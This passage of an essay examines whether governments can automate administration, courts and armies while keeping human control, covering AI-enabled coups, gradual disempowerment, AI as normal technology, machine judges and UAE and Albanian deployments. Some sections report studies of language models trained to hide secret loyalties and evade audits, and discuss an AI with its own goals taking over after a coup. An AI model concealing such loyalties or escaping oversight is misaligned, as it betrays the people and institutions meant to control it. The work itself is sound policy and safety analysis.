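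It does, however, leave a machine to judge who is a legitimate ruler, under guidance from a private company. The absolute ban covers only flagrant cases, and it forbids Claude to take part in a power grab but doesn't require it to prevent one. A plotter could look for a less scrupulous supplier, or a government could demand fewer limits from its existing one, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

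Ten thousand soldiers also decide more or less separately whether to refuse an order, so a commander can't be sure of all of them, but ten thousand copies of one AI system will probably make the same decision. This is a great advantage if the system is well designed, but whoever can retrain it can remove every refusal at once. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make this harder.

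### Sharing access and looking for hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends giving several groups access to the strongest systems, so that no one office has a monopoly. *Liberty by Design* proposes that legislatures and courts, still run by people, use AI to oversee an automated executive. A parliamentary committee with a system as good as the minister's could read her bill in time, and an auditor could check every tax investigation for political targeting.

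Shared access works less well if one party controls all the branches that share it. A legislature may also be able to use its AI to prove that the president is acting illegally, but the executive still commands the robots. And wider access to dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons, gives more people the chance to misuse them. The branches could share systems for analysis and oversight without sharing those capabilities, though the two may be hard to separate.

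Audits for hidden loyalties have had mixed results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with planted behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. Another AI system then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best additional tool, although results varied greatly with how the models had been trained. These audits are useful, but an army would want them to be much more reliable before it gave machines control of its weapons.

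The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better, but a competent plotter might hide a loyalty more carefully than researchers who wanted a fair test. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside questioning mostly missed hidden loyalties, while checks of the training data caught them, which makes access to a developer's records especially important. A ministry that receives only the finished system can't check those records, and if the company's executives are the suspects, outsiders need a legal right to inspect them.

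### Could the same machines protect the law?

Some people who take the danger seriously reply that obedient machines would make it easier to build an army that obeys the law. Soldiers can use their discretion to refuse a usurper, but generals can also use theirs to ignore an elected government. Machines that reliably followed a lawful chain of command would give voters and parliaments in practice the control they have on paper. Governments would also have strong reasons to stop a billionaire from assembling thousands of automated tanks, which would be hard to do in secret.

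This is a good reply to the idea that automation must favour plotters. It is less reassuring about a head of state who inherits an automated army from a predecessor who gave little thought to safeguards, because he doesn't need to build anything in secret. Replacing soldiers with machines removes people who might report a conspiracy, and the machines will report one only if somebody designed them to. Armed forces also find it harder to verify software than to test a physical weapon.

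So the outcome depends heavily on which safeguards a government requires when it buys the systems. But the officials who set those requirements may be the people the safeguards would restrain. It would be better to write the safeguards into law while an army still needs human soldiers, when a leader can't ignore their objections as easily.

### Whether anyone is left in control

This view differs from gradual disempowerment on whether any humans end up in control. Davidson and his co-authors expect a successful coup to leave one person or a small group in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think even presidents and owners could eventually lose control to institutions that no longer depend on them.

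The two dangers need different remedies. An audit can find a hidden loyalty, and a law-following system can refuse to help someone seize power illegally. Neither would do much about a gradual loss of influence in which machines replaced officials lawfully and openly. Keeping people in public jobs might help against both the seizure and the gradual loss, since those people could refuse orders and would still know how to do the work.

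The distinction may also disappear after a coup. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that somebody who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, and can't easily use other humans to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would have made an AI takeover much easier, which could leave no human in charge. If the AI obeyed the coup's leader, people would at least know who could give control back, though he would have little reason to do so.

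## The case that people would delegate and stay in charge

Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups both require governments to give machines a great deal of power that most people can't take back. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that institutions are much more likely to absorb AI slowly and keep control of it. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider it important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

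### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more. In their view, people would lose control only if capable systems first gained a lot of power, so they would rather keep the systems from gaining it. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, doubt that anyone could do this, and they concentrate instead on giving powerful systems good aims.

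A tax authority might own software that assesses returns better than any inspector, but the software has power over taxpayers only if the authority lets it open their bank records and issue binding demands. A machine doesn't take over an office just by being better at the work. Under the security engineering principle of "least privilege", each program gets only the access its job requires. But officials might well give a machine more access because it is better at the work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push them to do so.

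Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people working with AI can keep up with AI working alone. Chess is an exception, since a player with a chess program can hardly do better than follow it, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a minister with a good AI assistant could still question what her department's systems were doing.

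### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, factories gained little from it. Owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines and train workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades too, because organisations change much more slowly than software.

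They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm. In an earlier paper, they listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complicated models can fail in ways that testing misses. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made the tool look accurate in testing but didn't help it detect sepsis in new patients. Regulation, such as the European Union's strict requirements for high-risk AI, adds to the delay.

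This is decent evidence about speed, but weaker evidence about whether people stay in charge. If a judge always follows a formula, the formula decides bail, however simple it is.

### Jobs that consist of controlling machines

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. Factory workers already monitor automated lines and deal with breakdowns. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares the future professional to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. AI speeds up the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work, but leaves the rest to people. In a welfare department, officials might similarly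 set the criteria and answer for the results while software processed the claims.

People can stay in charge without approving every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to sign off on each one usually produces approval without scrutiny or lets a less careful competitor win. They prefer audits, alarms that call in a human, automatic stops and actions that staff can reverse. The disability claim roughly fits this approach, since software refuses it but officials check samples and can reopen the case.

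They expect market forces to encourage good control, because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. A benefits agency, however, has no competitors and may save money by wrongly refusing claims, so it would need legal duties and inspectors. Studies of human oversight are needed to establish whether the officials responsible for checking the software do so.

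### Who uses the machines, and for what

Schneier and Sanders put more weight on politics, arguing in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that officials govern with AI, which increases the power of whoever uses it. In late 2025, for example, the agency that runs Medicare started a programme that financially rewards vendors for using AI to quickly reject requests for treatment it considers wasteful. Officials could equally use AI to approve necessary treatment faster. Legislative staff can likewise use AI to turn the party leadership's instructions into bills, or to help individual members write their own without relying on lobbyists.

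Schneier and Sanders don't mind independent judges choosing their own AI tools, but they worry about one technology company's product becoming dominant throughout the courts. That company could influence thousands of rulings even if every judge in the country were human and free to ignore the software.

Sanders and Schneier's remedy is to elect leaders who act in the public interest and to make agencies disclose how they use AI, with independent inspectors to enforce the rules. But they report that the second Trump administration fired inspectors general and avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements. Since people rather than machines did this, it supports their view that the main problem is the aims of the people in charge. It also suggests that legal protections alone are not enough.

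### Moral reasons to keep people in some roles

The economist Daniel Susskind gives a reason why voters might insist on human officials even if machines did the work better. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, he asks what paid work would be left once machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. Part of his answer is "moral limits", tasks that people believe a human ought to do, such as sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon. Some people think only a person can be responsible for such a decision. Others value the solidarity between a human judge and the defendant, who can both reason.

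Susskind distinguishes these beliefs from mere preferences. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet human chess has become extremely popular because people like watching other people play. Such preferences can change. He doubts, for instance, that people would always choose a human doctor, however good the alternative became.

Moral limits may weaken too. If the case for human judges rests partly on the quality of their rulings, good enough rulings by a machine would eventually outweigh it. A case that rests entirely on who ought to judge could survive any improvement in machines, though Susskind expects that even people who hold this view would find their conviction tested. His question is also about work, and a judge could keep her job but lose all her power, like the caseworker who has to click "approve" on every file. A law that reserves sentencing to humans would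 therefore have to protect the judge's freedom to disagree with the machine as well as her job.

### The argument in steps

Together, these claims support an argument that a government can use a lot of AI without losing control of it:

1. Law creates public offices and their powers, so software can't fine anyone until somebody with legal authority allows it to.
2. Law can therefore reserve decisions to people, along with the right to overrule a machine or withdraw it.
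3. AI spreads slowly enough through high-stakes work for legislatures to make these rules in time.
4. The people in the reserved roles, with AI to help them, can understand and change what the machines do.
5. Voters can remove a government that ignores or repeals the rules.

The legal steps in this argument are the most secure. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Parliament gave computers that role and could take it back. The Act also shows that a legislature may willingly hand over decisions, as Parliament did long before modern AI.

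Critics reject different parts of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would keep much influence over a state that no longer needed their work, and they expect officials to stop understanding what the machines are doing. Trammell's argument about competition implies that countries that reserve roles for people would lose out to countries that don't. Davidson and his co-authors worry about a ruler whose machines obey him even when his orders are illegal. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address the military version of that worry. MacIntosh, who defends automating government, would question whether people should reserve these decisions for themselves at all.

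The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the timing, arguing that advanced AI won't be slow to spread and that there are no strict speed limits on its progress. It also rejects the idea that people can rely on controlling AI without aligning it. If that is right, officials in roles reserved for people would be much less secure than they looked.

There is some evidence that people will fight for rules of this kind. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes American dockworkers who went on strike and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban they had demanded. A US senator, Josh Hawley, has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks. The economist Tyler Cowen expects a "massive fight" over automation and won't predict the outcome. But the dockworkers were defending their own jobs, and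 it is less clear that voters would fight as hard to keep a benefits assessor they have never met.

### The claim of slow adoption in 2026

AI has improved a great deal since the essay appeared. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after the essay. They pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, so outsiders could not check how much of it the agents had copied. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

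Results like this don't refute the claim that adoption will be slow, since Narayanan and Kapoor always expected capability to run ahead of use. But the results do remove one reason for delay, because an agency has no use for a system that can't finish a long task. Software companies have adopted coding agents very quickly, which suggests that AI can spread fast where people can test the output and no law requires a human to do the work. The claim therefore looks more likely to hold for courts and welfare offices than for the economy as a whole.

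Narayanan's talk contains the best evidence on the other side. His team tested models that three leading companies released over roughly 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The team judged reliability by whether an agent performs consistently, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it has made a mistake, and fails in ways that people can repair.

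Suppose a benefits office uses an agent that handles 70% of claims correctly. If the agent is always right about certain kinds of claim, the office could give it those, but if every claim has a 30% chance of going wrong, the office couldn't leave any of them to it. Narayanan says the usual tests don't distinguish between these cases. He concludes that, for now, an agent can't be general-purpose, fully automated and used for high-stakes work all at once. Models released since July may be more reliable, so this conclusion could soon be out of date.

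He also reports that many companies are discovering the costs and legal liabilities of rushing to automate their business processes. The reorganisation of work that he expects to take decades has not really started, even in software engineering. This is good evidence that adoption has been slow so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Gradual adoption could indeed still lead to a very unusual outcome.

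### How Narayanan and Kapoor answer their critics

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) questions whether AI is normal and thinks its risks could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they never used slow adoption to argue that misuse would be slow. A company has to change its procedures before it can replace its staff, but an attacker can skip that step. By the same reasoning, although a president would still have to wait for robots to be available, slow adoption may not give much protection against one who is willing to ignore procurement rules.

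They want governments to deal with misuse by strengthening society's defences through ordinary policymaking, instead of using emergency powers that avoid democratic checks. But they concede that "sclerosis in the federal government" makes this difficult. That difficulty matters a lot for machine government, because reserving decisions to people requires legislatures to write good rules and keep them up to date.

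Another objection is that people could stay formally in control while AI made most of the decisions. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as accepting that AI could make most of Tim Cook's decisions at Apple. The post observes that people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle, and asks what they would do once machines replaced mental work too.

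In his talk, Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, because of the damage to human dignity and democratic government. He and Kulveit both think well-behaved machines could still leave people without a say, but they differ on whether people can prevent it. Narayanan thinks they can, through policy and politics, though he expects this to be hard and doesn't guarantee success. He limits his framework to the period before any break with past patterns, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, but doubts that self-improvement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

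### What would count against this view

The clearest evidence against this view would be if general-purpose agents spread through courts, tax authorities or benefits offices in a few years instead of a few decades, and nobody could change their decisions in time. It would also count against the view if careless adopters kept beating careful ones and regulators did nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong in their predictions about forecasting and persuasion if AI consistently beat trained teams at forecasting elections, or talked people into seriously sacrificing their own interests. They discount experiments in which subjects give up little, such as persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate anyway.

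If officials working with AI did no better than AI alone at ordinary government work, as has happened in chess, they would add only delay. The case for keeping them would then have to rest on their moral role and their power to refuse.

The political steps are harder to test, but they could fail visibly. With strong public support, a legislature might require that people make a certain decision, and the government might automate that decision anyway without losing in court or at the next election. One such case might be an ordinary scandal, but several in established democracies would suggest that voters could no longer enforce the rules.

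## Whether better decisions would justify rule by machines

Most people who debate whether humans will keep control of government assume that losing it would be bad. MacIntosh, who would automate even lawmaking, does not assume this, and several lawyers and engineers partly agree with him. If machines judged disputes more fairly than humans do and killed fewer civilians in war, it is not obvious what people would lose by handing over these jobs.

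### The complaint against human officials

Human officials are inconsistent, slow, sometimes corrupt and often biased. The Albanian government cited corruption when it named an AI system a minister in 2025. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that a judge may favour people who are tall or good-looking, lawyers who gave money to her election campaign, or whichever ruling might please a president who could promote her. Such favouritism is hard to detect, because nobody can reliably test her by giving her the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one. Testers can do that with software, as long as it retains nothing from the first case when it decides the second.

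Some people may benefit from the bias. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that a privileged majority may prefer human officials to decide whom the police watch, because it can rely on them to choose somebody else. Danaher doesn't endorse the suggestion, since programmers can build the same bias into software, but he thinks careful design might reduce it.

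None of this proves that a machine would do the same job better. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on things that are easy to quantify, which changes the decision itself. A benefits assessor has to decide whether a man with a damaged spine can work. A system with no good measure of his pain might assess how far he can walk instead. It could do this consistently for every claimant in the country and still refuse many people who can't work.

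### Volokh's test for a machine judge

Volokh would settle the matter with a competition, which he calls the Modified John Henry Test after the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges each write opinions in ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge, because courts can't hire only the best judges.

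The panel decides whether each opinion persuades it that the result is right. Volokh prefers this to asking which result is correct, because lawyers often disagree about that. A panel that wants compassion as well as logic can look for both. The machine would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result with the best opinion. If R is the set of possible results, M(r) is the most persuasive opinion for result r, and P measures persuasiveness, the machine picks a result r* such that:

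P(M(r*)) ≥ P(M(r)) for every r in R

Questions of fact need a different test. The program and the human judges would watch recordings of witnesses in cases where the testers already know the truth.

Volokh would judge a machine by how persuasive its opinions are, however it produces them. He imagines a Judge Hal that follows legal rules and a Judge Robby that generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. If Robby's opinions persuaded the panel more often, he would give Robby the job. The reasons in Robby's opinions might not be what caused its decisions, but he thinks human judges often can't say with confidence why they decided as they did either. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reports a lecture in which he said it was hard to justify preferring judges who produce a "worse work product".

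He would give the software more authority in stages, as a law firm makes an associate a partner once nobody needs to check every draft. It might first draft opinions for human judges and arbitrate commercial disputes if both sides agreed, and only later decide cases in court.

The test becomes less reliable as the machines get better at persuasion. If a mediocre lawyer persuades ten retired judges, the law is probably on his side, but a brilliant one might persuade them even when it isn't. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation. But they were resisting human advocates, and a program built to persuade could be much more persuasive. Showing the panel the program's best opinion for each side would help, because both arguments would then be equally skilful.

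Volokh concedes that a panel can't reliably judge predictions, such as whether a new legal rule will do more harm than good. Reliance on AI judges may also leave fewer people who know enough law to sit on the panel. He also assumes, in a footnote, that machines have not taken over the political offices. His AI judges would answer to human evaluators, and people could replace the software every three years or so. This argument supports delegation but gives little support to a government in which other software would also choose the judges.

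### Whether better service gives people more control

Kieffaber (2026) also keeps people in the legislature. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, he imagines a republic founded in 2030 where legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored language model called Judge.AI applies them. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a law rather than their own view of what it ought to achieve, have to welcome this.

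The model would also give opinions in advance. A woman who wanted to extend her house could ask whether the plans were legal and get an answer from the system that would later judge her. She would be better off than someone who has to build first and then wait two years for a court to interpret the planning rules.

This fits Davidson's argument, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people can gain control by handing decisions to aligned AI. Voters who choose a party that promises shorter hospital queues gain little control if the health ministry can't deliver them. With a more capable ministry, the same vote would give them more control. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, similarly holds that law and AI should both expand what people can do and help them achieve their goals.

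This is a good argument for competent government, and people who worry about losing control sometimes underrate it. But once the queues are short, patients may want longer appointments, and a ministry that nobody could redirect would keep aiming for short queues.

### Arkin's robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, claims in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life, and it won't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin also thinks robots could avoid people's habit of fitting new information to what they already expect. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

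Part of Arkin's evidence is a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that blocks an attack unless the attack satisfies rules drawn from the laws of war.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers set a fairly low standard, but it doesn't show that robots can do better. A robot might count the people near a target more accurately than a frightened young soldier. But the laws of war also require an attacker to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. Arkin's claim also depends on a commander who wants the robot to obey the law, since one who didn't could have the governor removed.

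### Danaher and the right to understand a decision

Danaher accepts that algorithms can produce better results and sometimes fairer procedures, but he still thinks people would lose something. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can act on it. He doesn't mean that computers seize power. His worry is about legitimacy, which a government needs if it is to have the right to force people to obey. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on procedures as well as results, because someone who cared only about results could justify cruelty to a witness if it made verdicts more accurate. He argues as follows:

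1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, even beside very different products. The workers know that this makes storage more efficient, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's help. Danaher fears that public decisions could become similarly hard for citizens to understand. He thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision, not just know its general purpose, though they don't need to follow every calculation. Trade secrets often prevent this, as do systems that learn their own rules from data and layers of software that different teams have built on top of each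 other.

Human review doesn't satisfy him either. Most citizens and courts would need experts to explain how the system worked, so power would pass from the algorithm to the experts.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. This seems right, since a claimant who never learns how a benefits office works may have nothing to complain about if it pays him correctly. The paper also doubts that standards developed for human rulers carry over to algorithms. That doubt is less convincing, because a man who loses his benefit still has a complaint against the state, whatever software it used.

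Language models have also weakened Danaher's second premise since he wrote in 2016, because they can now explain a decision in plain words. The explanation may not describe what happened inside the model, but the person it is sent to can still use it to change the outcome. If the man with the damaged spine reads that his medical evidence is too thin, sends in a scan and gets his benefit, he has taken part in the decision in the way that matters most to him. If the system then refuses him for a new reason, he has not taken part in that way, however clear the letter is.

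### Whether existing bureaucracies fail the same test

Many human institutions would fail Danaher's test too. Few taxpayers understand the tax code, and a benefits assessor can't fully explain her own judgment. Danaher acknowledges that people already defer to experts, but he sees this as a compromise they should end if they can. He also expects data-mining technology to widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

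For a decision to be legitimate, it seems reasonable to require that somebody can explain it, has the power to change it and can lose their job over it. Many agencies meet this standard, at least on paper, whereas hardly any modern state would be legitimate if ordinary people had to understand and take part in every decision that affects them. A department that delegated claims to software could also meet the standard, but only if a human there remained responsible.

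Human officials also have the advantage of living under the rules they apply. The assessor may need disability benefit herself one day. This is a modest safeguard, since some officials are unsympathetic anyway, but software doesn't provide it.

### Being killed or condemned by a machine

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on countries in 2013 to suspend the development and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on international rules. He objected partly on grounds of dignity, arguing that a human being should deliberate before anyone takes a life, and that a person targeted by a machine has no chance to appeal to an attacker's humanity.

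Much of the killing in war already happens without this sort of deliberation. An artillery crew may shell a position ten miles away without thinking about anyone in particular, and no one decides whom a landmine will kill. A defender of Heyns could fairly reply that these are bad precedents. But if robots would halve civilian deaths, it would be hard to tell the families of the people they could have saved that dignity required human soldiers. The dignity objection seems too weak to decide the matter on its own when the reduction is that large.

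The argument is more persuasive in a criminal court, because a sentence expresses a community's condemnation as well as setting a punishment. Volokh takes this seriously, and quotes a 1968 song by Yuliy Kim in which a lawyer defending Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia reproaches the judges for failing to understand people like themselves. He answers that defendants need compassionate judgments, which a machine could produce without feeling compassion.

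That might satisfy a defendant who mainly wants a shorter sentence, but it doesn't address part of the lawyer's complaint. He thinks the judges should be ashamed, and there would be no point in saying that to a machine. Still, having human judges didn't help.

### Weizenbaum's list

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers work that calls for wisdom or human understanding. His examples are usually said to include judges, police officers, soldiers, therapists and people who care for the elderly.

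One of his reasons was that nobody knew how to make computers wise, but advances in technology could change that. The other was that a computer has not lived a human life, so however capable it became, it would reach even a correct judgment on grounds that no human being should accept.

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, replied on behalf of women and minorities that she would rather take her chances with an impartial computer. This is a strong reply to anyone who compares machines with an ideal human judge, but it is weaker if the computer learned from the decisions of the judges she distrusted.

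### Why a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), revived an old argument about slavery. A slave with a kind master might do as he pleases all his life, but he is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, freedom means that nobody has unchecked power over you. A tax that citizens control through fair institutions takes their money but doesn't make them unfree.

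This argument applies quite directly to a machine government that treats people well and can't be overruled. If the software is only a tool, the people who direct it are the masters, and if it has aims of its own, it is close enough to a master for the argument to work. The objection that software has no will, and so can't be anyone's master, fits only software that has no aims and that nobody directs. Such software may be more like bad weather, but that would be little comfort to someone who can't appeal against a fine.

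Critics of Pettit say that the likelihood of interference is what matters. If engineers could prove that a machine would always be benevolent, its subjects would be safer than people have been under any human ruler. But they would still need its permission to live differently. If they chose slower economic growth in return for quieter towns, and the machine judged this to be a mistake, it would refuse out of benevolence.

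The argument doesn't apply to a system that people can overrule and withdraw, so it allows a great deal of automation, provided that these powers work in practice.

### Huq's doubts about human deciders

European law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a computer's risk score can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers justifications for such rules based on accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on society as a whole. He concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision.

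It is hard even to say what the right would guarantee. People design every system and choose the data it learns from, so every machine decision involves some human judgment. Huq therefore thinks the right must require a person to exercise judgment after the machine has classified someone. The dignity objection to robot weapons has the same problem, because a human commander will normally have sent the robot.

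Human intervention after a machine has decided can also make things worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which the parents who appeal against low grades are mostly wealthy, and their children deserved those grades. If flawed human reviewers raise the grades, the total number of errors goes up.

Huq uses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. One conscientious person found the error. Huq's general remedy is a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality. This would do more for the next thousand applicants than relying on someone conscientious to notice each mistake. But Taylor needed somebody to correct her own file, and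 a state could offer both this right and human correction of individual errors.

Huq would also keep machines away from decisions that require moral judgment or have no measurable outcome to predict. His approach covers welfare claims and bail but excludes many matters that civil and criminal trials now settle. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes his concession that algorithms might be unable to match humans at some decisions. Huq would have courts and regulators decide whether a machine is well calibrated. He gives good reasons to doubt that a human should decide every case, but not to doubt that humans should control the system.

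### What better machines could fix

Engineers could in principle deal with bias, poor evidence, hacking and mistakes about who is a civilian. They could also make systems easier to understand, which would answer part of Danaher's objection. Engineering alone would not secure participation, because a claimant needs a legal right to be heard and someone who has to listen.

Better performance would not answer Pettit's worry and might make it more pressing. If the machines rarely made mistakes, a government would struggle to justify paying for appeal courts and trained staff who could take over. Heyns's objection, and Weizenbaum's about the grounds of a judgment, would also remain, though people might reasonably decide that saving enough lives outweighed them.

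The case for machines is strongest for tasks where people already agree on what a good result is, such as detecting tax fraud. It is much weaker for deciding how much to tax, because a machine can't settle that question by being more accurate.

### What people say they want

In January 2019, IE University in Spain asked more than 2,500 adults in eight European countries whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country. About a quarter were in favour. For a survey published in May 2021, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of Britons were against. Outside Europe, 75% of people surveyed in China were in favour and 60% of Americans were against.

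The questions were different, so these results don't show that support doubled in two years. The later question also involved having fewer politicians, which many people would welcome no matter what replaced them. The answers don't show whether people wanted an AI they could never vote out.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) tested that kind of distinction in an experiment with 572 people in Germany. Participants considered European Union political decisions made by elected institutions, as they are now, by an AI system alone, or by both together. They thought decisions by AI alone were illegitimate. They rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as the existing one for its process and results, but thought the existing one gave citizens more of a say. This is better evidence than the parliamentary question, though it comes from one country.

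People sometimes reject a machine even when it clearly works better. Huq reports that in 2018, after pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over the search found far fewer defective pipes.

All three surveys came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and opinions may have changed a lot since. Volokh expects people to get used to AI judges, as they did to in vitro fertilisation, which 26% of Americans approved of in 1969 and 60% in 1978. The comparison gives his prediction some support, but nobody had to use in vitro fertilisation, whereas people usually can't choose whether to obey a court.

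## Government offices: does the person with the final say really decide?

By late 2026, several governments had promised to hand much of their administration to AI, but most of the systems officials have described in any detail prepare work for a person to approve. That approval is meant to keep people in charge. It works only if the person can recognise a wrong decision and stop it, and many offices make this difficult.

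### What governments have announced and what is running

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of federal sectors and services would move to AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. He also promised to assess ministers partly on how quickly they make the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

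A month later, the government launched its first four agents. WAM, the state news agency, announced in *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) that one supports purchasing teams and another helps check tax data. A third finds information for staff who deal with the public, and the last helps technicians with IT problems. An official could still make the decision in all four jobs. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who runs the project, says in WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) that his own ministry has about 140 AI assistants.

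The cabinet did not approve a full strategy until 25 November, seven months into the two years. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the target as moving half of government operations, services and procedures to models "supported by Agentic AI". The milder wording may only be due to translation, but it could cover arrangements as different as an official reading an AI summary before she grants a work permit and an agent refusing permits with no official involved. Mohamed Roushdy of Reem Finance, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thinks 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, mainly simple ones with many users. He expects problems with trust and accountability to limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

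The public will notice the change mainly through Mira, an assistant due in March 2027. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) lists work permits, passports, health care and education as Mira's first uses. Ministries will build their agents on FedAI, a shared platform that 17 outside partners have joined, so the ministries may come to rely on the same suppliers.

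Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the plan reckless. They particularly object to judging ministries by speed of adoption, a measure they think suits a software vendor. UAE officials reply that people will stay in charge, and one summed up the policy as "Human leads, AI enables". But Al Gergawi also wants to link AI training to promotions and performance reviews. An official who kept overruling an agent would slow down the project on which the prime minister is assessing her boss.

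In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and a role in public procurement, but Diella has no legal powers. The German broadcaster DW noted that the official list of ministers left it out, and that the president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. Rama says in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) that the government is not delegating final decisions to Diella.

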